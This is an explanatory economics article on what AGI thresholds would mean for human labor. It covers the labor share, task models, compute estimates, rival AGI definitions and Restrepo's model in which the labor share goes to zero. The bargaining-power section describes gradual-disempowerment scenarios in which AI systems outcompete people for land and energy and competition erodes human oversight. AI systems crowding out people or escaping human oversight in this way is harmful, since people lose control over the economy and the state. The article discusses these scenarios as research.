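# Artificial general intelligence thresholds and the economy's need for human labor

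## What human input to production means and how it is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all, or nearly all, the work people can do. Definitions differ on how much work that covers and whether it includes physical work. The idea that AGI would leave the economy with little need for human labor goes back at least to Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1960 that AI would soon be able to replace all human labor (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*). His prediction was wrong, but recent progress in AI has revived the idea, and economists now have formal models of how it might happen.

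"Need for human labor" can mean the number of jobs, the range of things only people can do, what workers earn compared with the owners of machines, or how much output would fall if everyone stopped working. An economy can need human labor in one sense but not in another, and much of the disagreement about AGI comes from people using the phrase in different senses.

### Inputs, output and wages

The simplest description of production has two inputs. Capital, written K, covers machines, buildings, software and computing resources. Labor, L, is the work people supply. A production function, Y = F(K, L), gives the economy's output, Y, for any combination of the two. Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both inputs doubles output.

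The marginal product of labor is the extra output from one more unit of labor with everything else unchanged. In a competitive market, the wage equals this marginal product. Trammell and Korinek give the usual explanation that if a firm pays workers less than they add to output, a rival will offer them more, and if it pays them more than they add, it will lay them off. The same reasoning applies to the rent on a machine. Trammell and Korinek also assume in their models that everyone who wants work at the going wage has it. They consider this assumption harmless for an economy like that of the past century but less safe if wages fall far.

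Under constant returns, these payments add up to total output. The labor share is the fraction of output that workers receive as compensation, or wage × labor ÷ output. The capital share is the fraction that goes to the owners of capital. With only these two inputs, the two shares sum to one.

The wage depends on how much the last unit of labor adds to production, not on how much the average unit adds. If workers are plentiful, one more adds little and the wage is low, even if production would be impossible without any workers.

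### What happens when machines become plentiful

Whether more machines help or hurt workers depends on how easily machines can replace them. The elasticity of substitution measures this as the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of machines to labor when machines become 1% cheaper relative to labor. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero because people buy them in equal numbers whatever their relative price. When the elasticity is infinite, buyers choose whichever input is cheaper.

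Suppose an economy has 2 units of machines and 2 units of labor, and machines then increase to 20 while labor stays at 2. The table shows the results for three production functions. Output levels can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Production function | Elasticity | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1/K + 1/L), complements | 0.5 | 1 → 1.82 | 0.25 → 0.83 | 50% → 91% |
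| (√K + √L)², imperfect substitutes | 2 | 8 → 34.6 | 2 → 4.16 | 50% → 24% |
| K + L, perfect substitutes | infinite | 4 → 22 | 1 → 1 | 50% → 9% |

In the top row, ten times as many machines produce less than twice the output. Output could not exceed 2 however many machines were added, because the 2 units of labor limit it. Labor is now the scarce input, so an extra unit of it adds 0.83 to output, up from 0.25, and workers receive 1.65 of the 1.82 units produced.

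In the bottom row, a machine does exactly what a worker does. One more worker adds one unit of output both before and after the machines arrive, so the wage stays at 1. Workers still earn 2 in total, but now out of 22 instead of 4.

A large fall in the labor share is not by itself evidence that workers are getting poorer. In the middle row, the labor share falls by more than half while the wage more than doubles. Trammell and Korinek show that when capital and labor are the only inputs and the elasticity of substitution between them is finite, more capital always raises the wage. The labor share falls if the elasticity is above one and rises if it is below one. If there is also a third input in fixed supply, such as land, the wage can fall once machines are perfect substitutes for people.

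Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor are almost always below one. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a meta-analysis with a mean of 0.3 and newer studies that range from 0.4 to 0.7. It also notes that the share of US private-business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% more recently, even though computing power has grown rapidly, which is what an elasticity below one would predict. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models AI as a separate kind of capital and finds that better AI raises wages unless the elasticity between AI and labor is well above standard estimates.

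This is decent evidence about the machines firms have bought so far, but much weaker evidence about AGI. Trammell and Korinek point out that when two inputs are perfect substitutes, firms buy both only if their prices match. A machine that could replace a worker completely but costs ten times as much would therefore not show up in the data, and the estimated elasticity would look low until the machine's price fell.

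### Production as a set of tasks

Treating capital and labor as two single quantities also hides most of what automation does, because machines take over particular tasks, not labor in general. Economists therefore often use a task model, in which output comes from many tasks, each done by either people or machines. Joseph Zeira published an early version in 1998. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) uses the example of making a shirt, which involves designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving, dyeing, accounting, marketing and transport. The paper defines automation as technology that lets capital do a task people used to do.

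Even when a machine can do a task, a firm will use it only if it is cheaper than a worker for the same result. If a clerk costs $40 an hour and processes eight claims an hour, each claim costs $5. Software that costs $10 an hour and processes one claim an hour costs $10 per claim, so the firm keeps the clerk. At two claims an hour the costs are equal, and above that rate the firm switches to the software.

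Acemoglu and Restrepo divide automation's effects on workers into a displacement effect, as capital takes over tasks, and a productivity effect, as cheaper production raises output and with it the demand for labor in the remaining tasks. A third effect, reinstatement, counters displacement when new tasks appear in which people have the advantage. In their model, automation always lowers the labor share of the industry where it happens, whatever the elasticity, but total demand for labor may rise or fall. It is most likely to fall when the machine is only slightly better than the workers it replaces, because displacement is then large and the gain in output is small.

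This is consistent with the top row of the table, where more machines raised the labor share to 91%, because machines in that example became more plentiful at the jobs they already had and took on no new ones. Automation moves the boundary between the two kinds of task. Machines have been both growing more plentiful and taking over new tasks for two centuries, and these changes pull the labor share in opposite directions.

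### Four measures of human input

There are at least four reasonable ways to measure how much people contribute to production: the share of tasks they do, the hours they work (or the number of people employed), the labor share of income, and the output that would be lost if they stopped working.

Extending the example shows how much these can differ. There are still 20 units of machines and 2 of labor, but output now comes from a large number of equally important tasks with an elasticity of 0.5 between them. Machines are spread evenly over the tasks they can do, and people are spread evenly over the rest. With half the tasks automated, this is the complements case with output multiplied by four. The share of automated tasks then rises.

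| | Half the tasks automated | 80% automated | 90% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks people do | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Labor supplied | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Output | 7.3 | 19.2 | 22.0 |
| Wage | 3.31 | 3.70 | 1.21 |
| Labor share | 91% | 38% | 11% |
| Output lost if half of labor stops | 48% | 28% | 10% |
| Output lost if all labor stops | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Hours worked stay the same across the table, while the labor share falls from 91% to 11%. In every case, production is impossible without people, because the last tenth of the tasks is essential and only people can do it.

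The share of tasks done by people is the measure closest to what AI researchers talk about, but it is the hardest to pin down because work has no natural units. "Prepare the accounts" is one task or forty, depending on who writes the list. Jones and Tonetti needed a history of automated tasks for their growth accounting, so they queried ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call this measurement "heroic". Even with a perfect count, you couldn't infer what people earn. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the labor share equals the share of tasks people do only when the elasticity is one. In the table, people do half the tasks and take 91% of the income, because labor is scarcer relative to its tasks than machines are to theirs.

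Hours and employment are easier to measure, and governments survey them. They also feed into labor productivity, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity Measures* define as an index of real output divided by an index of hours worked. But an hour counts the same whether the worker is indispensable or barely worth hiring. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes a long-run economy in which people may keep working for positive wages while the labor share approaches zero. Employment figures from such an economy might look ordinary despite the fall in the labor share.

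The fourth measure, also from Restrepo, is the output that would be lost if people stopped working. If half of us stopped working today, he writes, the economy would collapse, whereas in his AGI economy "we would not be missed." This is probably what most people have in mind when they ask whether the economy needs them. Nobody can observe this loss without an experiment that no country would agree to run. Its size also depends on how many people stop (compare the last two rows of the table) and for how long, since firms might fill some of the empty jobs with machines if they had a few years.

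The labor share does give a lower bound on the share of output that would be lost without workers. Under competition, every worker earns what the last one adds to output. Earlier workers add at least as much as the last, so removing all of them, with the stock of machines fixed, must reduce output by at least their combined pay. When machines and people are perfect substitutes, the loss equals the labor share. In the K + L economy, for example, removing the workers lowers output from 22 to 20, or 9%. Otherwise the loss is larger, sometimes much larger. In the last column of the table, the labor share is 11% and the loss is 100%.

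So a high labor share is good evidence that production depends on people. A low one doesn't establish that it has stopped doing so.

### The labor share in official statistics

Of the four, the labor share is the one that most economic models of AGI make predictions about, and statisticians have published it for decades, but it is less reliable than it looks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the US labor share* defines it for the United States as total compensation, including benefits, divided by the value of output over the same period. The headline series covers the nonfarm business sector, about three quarters of the economy. It excludes government, private households and nonprofit institutions because statisticians estimate their output largely from their workers' pay, so dividing pay by output there reveals little.

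Labor income is hard to measure for the self-employed. A plumber who owns her van earns a single income that is partly a wage and partly a return on the van, and no record separates the two. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. In 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, this assumption put their labor income above their total income, which implies a negative return on their capital. In a 2013 study, the economists Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin attributed about a third of the decline in the US labor share to this assumption.

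The denominator of the labor share can be either gross or net output. Gross output includes spending to replace worn-out capital, while net output excludes it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses gross output, which suits a comparison of pay with productivity, but considers net output better for measuring how much of the available consumption workers get. The gap between the two matters more as firms shift toward equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete quickly. Both versions count a chief executive's salary as labor income, just as they do a cleaner's, so the labor share could hold steady while most people's pay fell.

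None of this affects the arithmetic that connects the labor share to growth. Total labor income equals output multiplied by the labor share. For small changes, then,

growth of the labor share = growth of total labor income − growth of output.

The labor share falls whenever output grows faster than total labor income, whether wages are rising, flat or falling. For example, if the labor share is 60% and in a year output grows by 10% and total labor income by 4%, the share drops to about 56.7%, even though workers as a group earn more than before. Equivalently, the labor share falls when hourly compensation grows more slowly than output per hour, if both are adjusted using the same price index. These relationships follow from the definition of the labor share and don't depend on any theory of AI or automation.

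## The argument and the thresholds it depends on

The argument that AGI would shrink human input to production has six steps:

1. Capability: AI can do the work people now do.
2. Cost parity: AI does that work to the required standard for no more than people cost.
3. Compute: the economy has enough chips, and enough power to run them, to do the work at full scale.
4. Adoption: firms hand the work over.
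5. Coverage: the work they hand over includes every task that output depends on.
6. Human input therefore shrinks.

Any of these thresholds can go unmet even if the earlier ones are met. Much of the public discussion of AGI is about capability alone, but the economic conclusion depends on meeting all of them.

If machines can't do a task, the later thresholds don't matter for that task. Restrepo represents capability with a compute requirement, the amount of computing needed to replace one unit of human work, and sets it to infinity for work that no machine can do. Employers then have to hire people for that work whatever compute costs, and a shortage of people with the skill can raise their pay.

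### From capability to cost parity

Suppose a task costs $40 when a person does it and $400 when AI does it equally well. AI already has the capability, but a firm that watches its costs will keep the person. If the AI cost halves every year, it falls to $200, $100 and $50 over three years and reaches $40 after about 3.3 years. The wait depends on the starting gap and on how fast the cost falls:

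| Starting cost of AI (person: $40) | Falls 50% a year | Falls 20% a year | Falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 3.3 years | 10.3 years | 21.9 years |
| $4,000 | 6.6 years | 20.6 years | 43.7 years |
| $40,000 | 10.0 years | 31.0 years | 65.6 years |

A hundredfold cost gap that halves every year closes sooner than a tenfold gap that shrinks by 20% a year. Forecasts of when AI will replace people at a task therefore depend heavily on how long rapid cost declines last.

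In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that the gains from better algorithms and hardware will last. By the figures they cite, better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, and more efficient hardware contributed another factor of 45. But the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, and algorithms eventually reach theoretical limits too.

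They also cite an estimate that, for tasks computer vision systems can already do, employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation fell by 50% a year. Halving a cost every year for twenty years cuts it by a factor of about a million, so the estimate must reflect tasks where automation starts out far more expensive than labor, presumably because a firm would have to build a system for something that takes an employee a few minutes a day. General-purpose AI should have less of this problem, because one developer can spread the cost of a model over thousands of customers.

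The $400 also has to include everything needed to reach the required standard. If $30 of it pays a person to check the result and only the other $370 halves each year, parity takes 5.2 years, and the firm still buys $30 of human work per task afterwards. If checking costs $40 or more, the machine never reaches parity, however cheap it becomes.

The worker doesn't necessarily leave when AI reaches parity, either. In the original example, AI costs $25 after four years, and a person willing to accept slightly less can keep the task. Hours worked might not change, even though pay for the task has fallen by more than a third.

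### Compute, adoption and coverage

Even if AI costs the same as human labor on one task at today's compute prices, it may not on all tasks at once. If every firm switched to AI at the same time, demand for chips would push up their price and the AI cost would rise above $40 again.

Restrepo puts the world's peak computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second, citing a 2023 source, and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a crude estimate that the world's computers could match 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Matching a billion workers at the same efficiency would take 10,000 to a million times as much capacity.

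Computing capacity has grown since 2023, and brains may be a poor guide to how much computation a task needs. Korinek and Suh point out in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) that a basic computer adds two numbers in one operation, while a brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. Other tasks that people find effortless, such as seeing, require a great deal of computation. The estimate could be wrong by a large factor in either direction, but it shows why having enough compute is a separate condition from capability.

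Restrepo assumes that compute grows without limit, as a premise separate from AGI. Thompson and colleagues object that if the cost per task falls slowly, investment in compute could level off, and the economy could settle into a state with a bounded stock of compute. People would then still do much of the work even though AGI existed, because machines would be too expensive to replace them.

The next condition is adoption, which Song (2026) models separately from capability in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*. As AI improves, the share of tasks it could do rises toward 100% and the cost of replacing a worker falls. The share that firms actually automate rises gradually toward that ceiling, and does so faster once AI costs no more than the wage. The model therefore puts the date when AI could replace nearly everyone before the date when it has done so. Song also predicts that profits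 will collapse. That prediction, unlike the gap between the two dates, depends on the assumption that only human labor creates new value, which few economists accept.

Researchers disagree about how long that gap will last. Korinek and Suh suggest that society may reserve some jobs, such as priest, judge and lawmaker, for people even after machines can do them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect competition to close the gap, because firms that insist on close human oversight will lose to firms that don't. They add that employers face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes when they hire people, but few equivalent costs when they use AI. Their argument is persuasive for software companies and freight brokers, but much less so for courts, which have no competitors.

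If firms adopt AI widely but it can't do every task, human labor can become more valuable. In the earlier example, where half the tasks were automated, workers received 91% of income because output still depended on the tasks only they could do.

Even if the first five steps hold, human input might not shrink by every measure. In Restrepo's model of the long run, labor's share of income falls, but hours worked may not.

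### Which steps each definition of AGI covers

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The word "most" is a problem for the coverage step because output may still depend on the remaining work. In the earlier example, machines did 80% of the tasks and people still received 38% of income. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also finds it unclear which tasks qualify and what "most" means. Measuring "most" by tasks, hours or wages would give three different thresholds.

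The Charter has no cost condition either, so a system that costs ten times a worker's wage might qualify. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists cost, occupations, quality, supervision and time among the boundaries OpenAI left open. In the company's statement of principles, *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), restated the mission of making AGI benefit humanity but did not repeat the definition or fill these gaps.

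Other economic definitions are more specific. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes one common in forecasting, which requires AI to be able to automate more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025, whether or not firms use it. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) recounts leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. Profits show that customers are paying for the product, but a company could earn that much from tools that make employees more productive without replacing any of them.

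Google DeepMind's researchers define AGI by what a system can do, not by its economic effects. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) grade systems against adults who have the relevant skill. "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and "Expert AGI" reaches the 90th percentile. They place OpenAI's threshold higher still, at "Exceptional AGI", so two people who both predict AGI by 2030 could mean systems two levels apart. Google DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), still measures systems against human cognitive abilities.

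Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, whether or not it is deployed, because law, ethics and social attitudes can keep a capable system out of use. They criticize the Charter for seeming to require deployment, since AI produces economic value only when someone uses it. That reading is debatable, because "outperform" can just as well describe an ability.

Korinek and Suh set a higher threshold, the ability to perform every task humans can. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs for them, and an automation index marks the hardest task machines can currently do. If human tasks have a maximum difficulty, the index eventually passes it and automation is complete. Otherwise, some tasks always remain for people.

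Their baseline model also makes the strong assumption that once machines can do a task, one unit of capital does as much of it as one unit of labor. Capital never costs more than labor in the model, so machines reach cost parity as soon as they can do a task, and the $400 task can't occur. Anyone who puts an AGI date from a capability forecast into this model will predict the economic effects too early.

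Under Restrepo's definition, AGI exists once a finite amount of compute is enough to do every kind of valuable work. The definition has no cost condition, so a task that AI could do only at a cost of $400 million would still count as one it can do. He includes social tasks such as therapy, on the grounds that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch. If that takes an enormous amount of compute, people may keep the job.

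Thompson and colleagues doubt that this works for everything. Spectators value sport because people struggle and achieve in it, and it is hard to see how any amount of compute could supply that. They propose a less demanding definition, in which AI only has to be able to do some set of tasks sufficient for output to grow without limit.

As stated, the definition is compatible with steadily rising pay. The earlier imperfect-substitutes example, (√K + √L)², meets it, since output grows without limit as machines are added, even with no more human work. With labor fixed at 2 units, increasing machines from 2 units to 2,000 raises the wage from 2 to 32.6, although labor's share falls to 3%. To rule this out, the definition would also have to require that an extra unit of the remaining human work never becomes worth more than some fixed amount. Thompson and colleagues mention this condition when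 they motivate the definition.

| Definition | Work AI must be able to do | Physical work | Cost | Use by firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter | Most economically valuable work | Unclear | No condition | Disputed |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | Most cognitive tasks, at the median of skilled adults | Not required | No condition | Not required |
| Korinek and Suh | All tasks people can do | Mainly in an extension of the model | Parity built into the model | Immediate in the baseline |
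| Restrepo | All valuable work | Included | Any finite amount of compute | Not required |
| Thompson and colleagues | Enough tasks for unlimited growth | Only if growth needs it | Any finite amount of compute | Not required |

A forecast that uses one row of this table can't be combined directly with an economic result that uses another. For example, reaching "Competent AGI" in 2030 would not by itself trigger anything in Restrepo's model.

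### Cognitive and physical work

The rows differ most on physical work. Restrepo suggests that the work growth can't do without may include feeding and sheltering people, producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and delivering goods. Morris and colleagues observe that machines' physical abilities lag behind their cognitive ones. AI that could do every desk job but none of the work Restrepo lists would meet their threshold and still fail the coverage step.

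How long this delay lasts depends on why physical work is hard to automate. Korinek and Suh think the difficulty is largely computational. Walking over rough ground feels easy to people but takes a machine a lot of computing, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. If Korinek and Suh are right, progress in AI should allow machines to do physical tasks as well.

But robots also need motors, batteries and repairs. Restrepo allows for this by treating compute, where necessary, as a bundle of computing and energy. This simplifies the mathematics but hides the very different rates at which the parts may get cheaper. If $60 of a $400 robotic task pays for wear on the machine, and that part never gets cheaper, the task's cost cannot fall to $40 even if computing is free.

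### Bargaining power

Some writers worry more about workers losing influence than losing wages. Workers have leverage over anyone who needs their labor because they can refuse to work.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and they can't function without human labor and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Even regimes that treated people terribly depended on them, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. AI could end that dependence. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens, and AI companies could use their wealth to obtain policies that made them wealthier.

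In the milder of the argument's two outcomes, people remain well off through investments or government transfers but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the more severe one, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is growing fast.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine draw a similar conclusion from the politics of oil in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that powerful organizations care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the organizations' power. Governments that depend on oil revenue have less reason to pay for schools, since an educated public adds little to their income, and they often serve their citizens poorly. Drago and Laine expect AI revenue to have the same effect on a larger scale, because AI keeps improving and doesn't run out. They are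 concerned with more than inequality, and Laine's earlier essay, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, emphasizes the position of humanity as a whole over the gap between rich and poor.

All of this depends on the same six steps, and a low labor share alone is not enough to bring it about. In the earlier example with 90% of tasks automated, workers received only 11% of income but could still have shut down the economy if they could organize. For people to lose their leverage, the output lost when they stop working has to become small. AI must also be able to replace the soldiers, police and officials a government relies on, at a price the government can afford.

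*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', for assuming uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stalled before AI covered essential work, people would keep much of their leverage. But workers could lose ground even before AI reaches cost parity because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, firms and students have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to take over.

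The main reply is that political power doesn't have to come from work. Pensioners vote and receive large transfers long after they have stopped producing anything. The source of a government's money also doesn't appear to determine how it treats people. Norway put its oil money into a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both autocracies with similar resource income per person, but child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109.

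Drago and Laine discuss these cases. They answer that Norway was a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy before it found oil, and that few countries have both. They cite an account in which Oman's rulers built a welfare state because they feared revolt, but AI surveillance and cheap drones could make revolts much easier to suppress. They also think a country that taxed AI heavily to pay everyone an income could fall behind its rivals.

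The study of oil discoveries they cite gives some support to both sides. Most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. That is encouraging for established democracies, though by Drago and Laine's figures Norway gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil. Its government still depends on other sources, including people who work, for most of its money. So even Norway, the best case for the reply, doesn't show what would happen in a democracy that could do without its workers.

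## The case that labor's share of income goes to zero once AI can do all essential work

The worry about lost leverage rests on the assumption that production could continue without people. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo explains why labor's share of income would fall toward zero in such an economy. He discloses that he has served on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, an AI company, since May 2025.

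His model assumes both AGI, as he defines it, and compute that grows without limit. He describes AGI as a recipe for turning compute into work, so it is of little use without enough compute.

### An economy with two kinds of work

Suppose, for example, that an economy has 100 workers and needs both calculations and repairs, and that its output is √(calculations × repairs). Each worker can do one calculation or one repair. One unit of compute can do one calculation, but without AGI, no amount of compute can do a repair. With AGI, four units can do one repair.

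| Compute | Output, no AGI | Wage | Labor share | Output, AGI | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 50% | 100 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 400 | 200 | 1 | 50% | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 3,600 | 600 | 3 | 50% | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |
| 40,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 50% | 10,100 | 1 | 1% |

Until compute reaches 400, AGI changes nothing, because the chips that could do repairs are worth more doing calculations. Beyond 400, chips start doing repairs too, the wage stops rising, and labor's share begins to fall.

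### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo calls a kind of work a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it. Repairs meet this definition. Without AGI, output keeps growing with only 100 repairs, but the value of one more repair rises from 1 to 10 as compute grows from 400 to 40,000. Besides the physical work mentioned earlier, his examples of bottlenecks include science, decision making and national security.

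Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while the amount and price of that work stay bounded. He suggests hospitality, literature, design, customer support, judicial work and possibly academic economics as examples.

In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about the paper, the economists Benzell and Fradkin disagree over whether "bottleneck" is a good name. Fradkin thinks it suggests a small step in a process that AI can't finish alone, such as supplying a bank account number. Benzell likes the concept and interprets it as an elasticity of substitution of one or less. But Restrepo's definition is wider. It would also cover labor in the earlier example, where the elasticity was two and the wage of a fixed workforce rose without limit as machines multiplied.

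The first result is that machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. This seems to conflict with comparative advantage, David Ricardo's theory of trade. In the example, AI needs four times as much compute for a repair as for a calculation, while people find both equally easy. People are therefore relatively better at repairs, so it might seem that the economy should leave all repairs to them.

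Suppose an economy with 40,000 units of compute used all of it for calculations and left repairs to people. It would do 40,000 calculations and 100 repairs. Moving four units of compute from calculations to repairs would lose about 0.1 units of output and gain about 10. Moving more compute would keep raising output until compute did 4,950 repairs, alongside the 100 that people do. All the workers would still do repairs, as comparative advantage predicts, but compute would do most of the repairs.

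Restrepo points out that Ricardo's theory does not require both countries to specialize. When one country is much larger than the other, it can make both goods, and its costs determine their relative price. In this analogy, AI is the large country.

### From multiplying to adding

Without AGI, output in the example equals √(compute × labor) once compute passes 100, so more compute makes every worker more valuable.

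Once chips do some of both jobs, a worker who does a repair frees four units of compute for something else. The 100 workers are then worth exactly as much as 400 extra units of compute, and the economy has in effect a single pool of compute + 4 × labor. The best plan puts half the pool into each kind of work. That produces (compute + 4 × labor)/2 calculations and (compute + 4 × labor)/8 repairs. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives

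output = ¼ × (compute + 4 × labor).

Once AI can do all essential work, the contributions of labor and compute to output add instead of multiplying, which makes people dispensable. With 40,000 units of compute, losing every worker would eliminate all output without AGI, but only 1% of it with AGI.

Restrepo proves the same for any production function with constant returns to scale. If all work is a bottleneck, output approaches

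Y = A × (machine compute + human compute).

Human compute is the amount of compute needed to replace everyone, assuming each person does the most compute-intensive work they can. A, which was ¼ in the example, is the output added by one more unit of compute. Output eventually grows at the same rate as machine compute, even with no other technological progress.

### Why wages stay positive but stop keeping up

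A worker's wage in this economy is A times the compute needed to replace them. In the example, that is ¼ × 4, or 1. The wage can't go higher, because employers would use chips instead. It stays above zero because chips are still scarce, and an employer who replaces a worker has to use chips that could have produced something else.

Supplementary work can stay entirely in human hands, but the cap still applies. Suppose the economy also has singers who can do nothing else, each singer adds 2 to output, and replacing one takes 20 units of compute. Those 20 units would add 5 elsewhere, so the singers keep their jobs. They each earn 2, well below the cap of 5. If replacing a singer took only four units, worth 1 elsewhere, AI would take over the singing. So customer support could be supplementary and still disappear as a human job if AI can do it with little compute.

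Total wages can nevertheless exceed their level before AGI. In the table, they double from 50 in an economy with no compute to 100 in one with AGI and plenty of compute, while labor's share falls from 100% to 1%. In the general proof, Restrepo imagines a small, representative group of workers leaving for a "no-AGI zone" and producing in the old way. Under constant returns, they would earn what such workers earned before. If that were more than they add to the AGI economy, total output would rise when they left. But a competitive economy already maximizes output, so this cannot happen. Workers as a group must therefore earn at least as much as before, although some of them may earn less.

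Wages can even keep rising in an extension of the model where AI also does scientific research, which makes both chips and people more productive. Growth then depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, which Restrepo measures with β. If compute grows by 20% a year and β is 2, technology improves by 10% a year and output grows by 30%. His formula for output implies that wages would also rise by 10% a year, so workers could buy more over time, although compute would limit what they earn relative to chips. Labor's share would still go to zero because output would grow much faster than wages.

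### Two paths to the same place

The path to this economy depends on whether compute or algorithms are the constraint. If AI can do repairs from the start and compute accumulates slowly, the wage in the example rises from 0.5 to 1 and stays there. If compute instead reaches 40,000 before anyone works out how to make AI do repairs, the wage climbs to 10, then drops to 1 when AI starts doing them. Both economies end up with the same wage and output, but workers in the second lose 90% of their pay at once.

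Restrepo calls these compute-binding and algorithm-binding transitions, and analyzes them for an economy in which all work is a bottleneck. When compute is the constraint, machines take over a group's tasks in order, starting with those that need the least compute. During each takeover, the group's wage falls gradually with the price of compute, then starts rising again once everyone has moved to other tasks. Total wages increase throughout.

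When algorithms are the constraint, firms adopt AI for a task as soon as it becomes capable, and wages can jump up or down. A group's wage always drops when AI masters the last task its members can do, because they lose the premium they earned as the only ones able to do essential work and now earn only what it costs to replace them. Workers whose tasks AI can't yet do may be paid extremely well.

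The present has features of both the algorithm-bound and compute-bound cases. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, describes it as algorithm-bound and cites the high pay of electricians and construction workers at data centers. But the boom in building data centers would raise their pay even if AI replaced nobody. Epoch AI reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026 as supply tightened, and in *Is a compute crunch coming?* it expects compute shortages for AI agents that work through long tasks. Thompson and colleagues expect algorithms to limit the automation of some tasks and compute to limit others.

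### How much compute it would take

The result that labor's share goes to zero describes a limit, and a limit has no date. Restrepo also derives a bound that applies along the way:

labor share ≤ human compute ÷ (human compute + machine compute).

The argument is that once AI can do all work, nobody earns more than the price of the compute that would replace them, while every unit of compute earns its full price.

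To estimate human compute, Restrepo uses the brain estimates given earlier but extends their range down to 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that rate, 8 billion people perform 8 × 10²⁴ operations per second. The bound is then 99.99% if machine compute is 10²¹, his figure for current capacity, and about 7% if it is 10²⁶.

An upper bound of 99.99% on labor's share of income allows almost any value, so AI's ability to do every job doesn't by itself lower that share. At these figures, the world's chips could do the work of only a million people. Even if that work were worth 100 times the average wage, income from the chips would be only about 1% of the total.

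Restrepo's figure for machine compute is now too low. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so 20 million of them can do about 4 × 10²² per second. That is 40 times Restrepo's figure, though the two may not count quite the same kind of operation. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations per second, one H100 matches two people and the whole stock matches 40 million. If a brain does 10¹⁸, it takes 500 H100s to match one person, and the stock matches 40,000. The bound on labor's share is above 99% in both cases.

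It may not stay there for long. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* data page. The table starts from 4 × 10²² at the end of 2025 and assumes that this growth continues.

| Machine compute | When reached | Bound at 10¹⁵ per person | Bound at 10¹⁸ per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²² | End of 2025 | 99.5% | Over 99.99% |
| 10²⁶ | 2034 | 7% | 99% |
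| 10²⁹ | 2041 | 0.008% | 7% |

If compute keeps growing this fast, a thousandfold difference in estimates of the brain's computing power moves the date by only about seven years. But if growth stopped at 10²⁶, the bound on labor's share would be 7% under the low estimate and 99% under the high one.

The dates are only illustrative, because estimates of the brain's computation are a weak proxy for human compute in the model. The model defines human compute as the amount an AI system would use to do a person's work, including the hardest part. That amount can differ greatly from what a brain uses, and better algorithms would reduce it.

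Machine compute is also hard to measure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts each chip's theoretical maximum speed, whether or not the chip is running in a data center yet. This leaves out memory and communication between chips, which matter a great deal for AI agents. An Epoch measure that includes them shows that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

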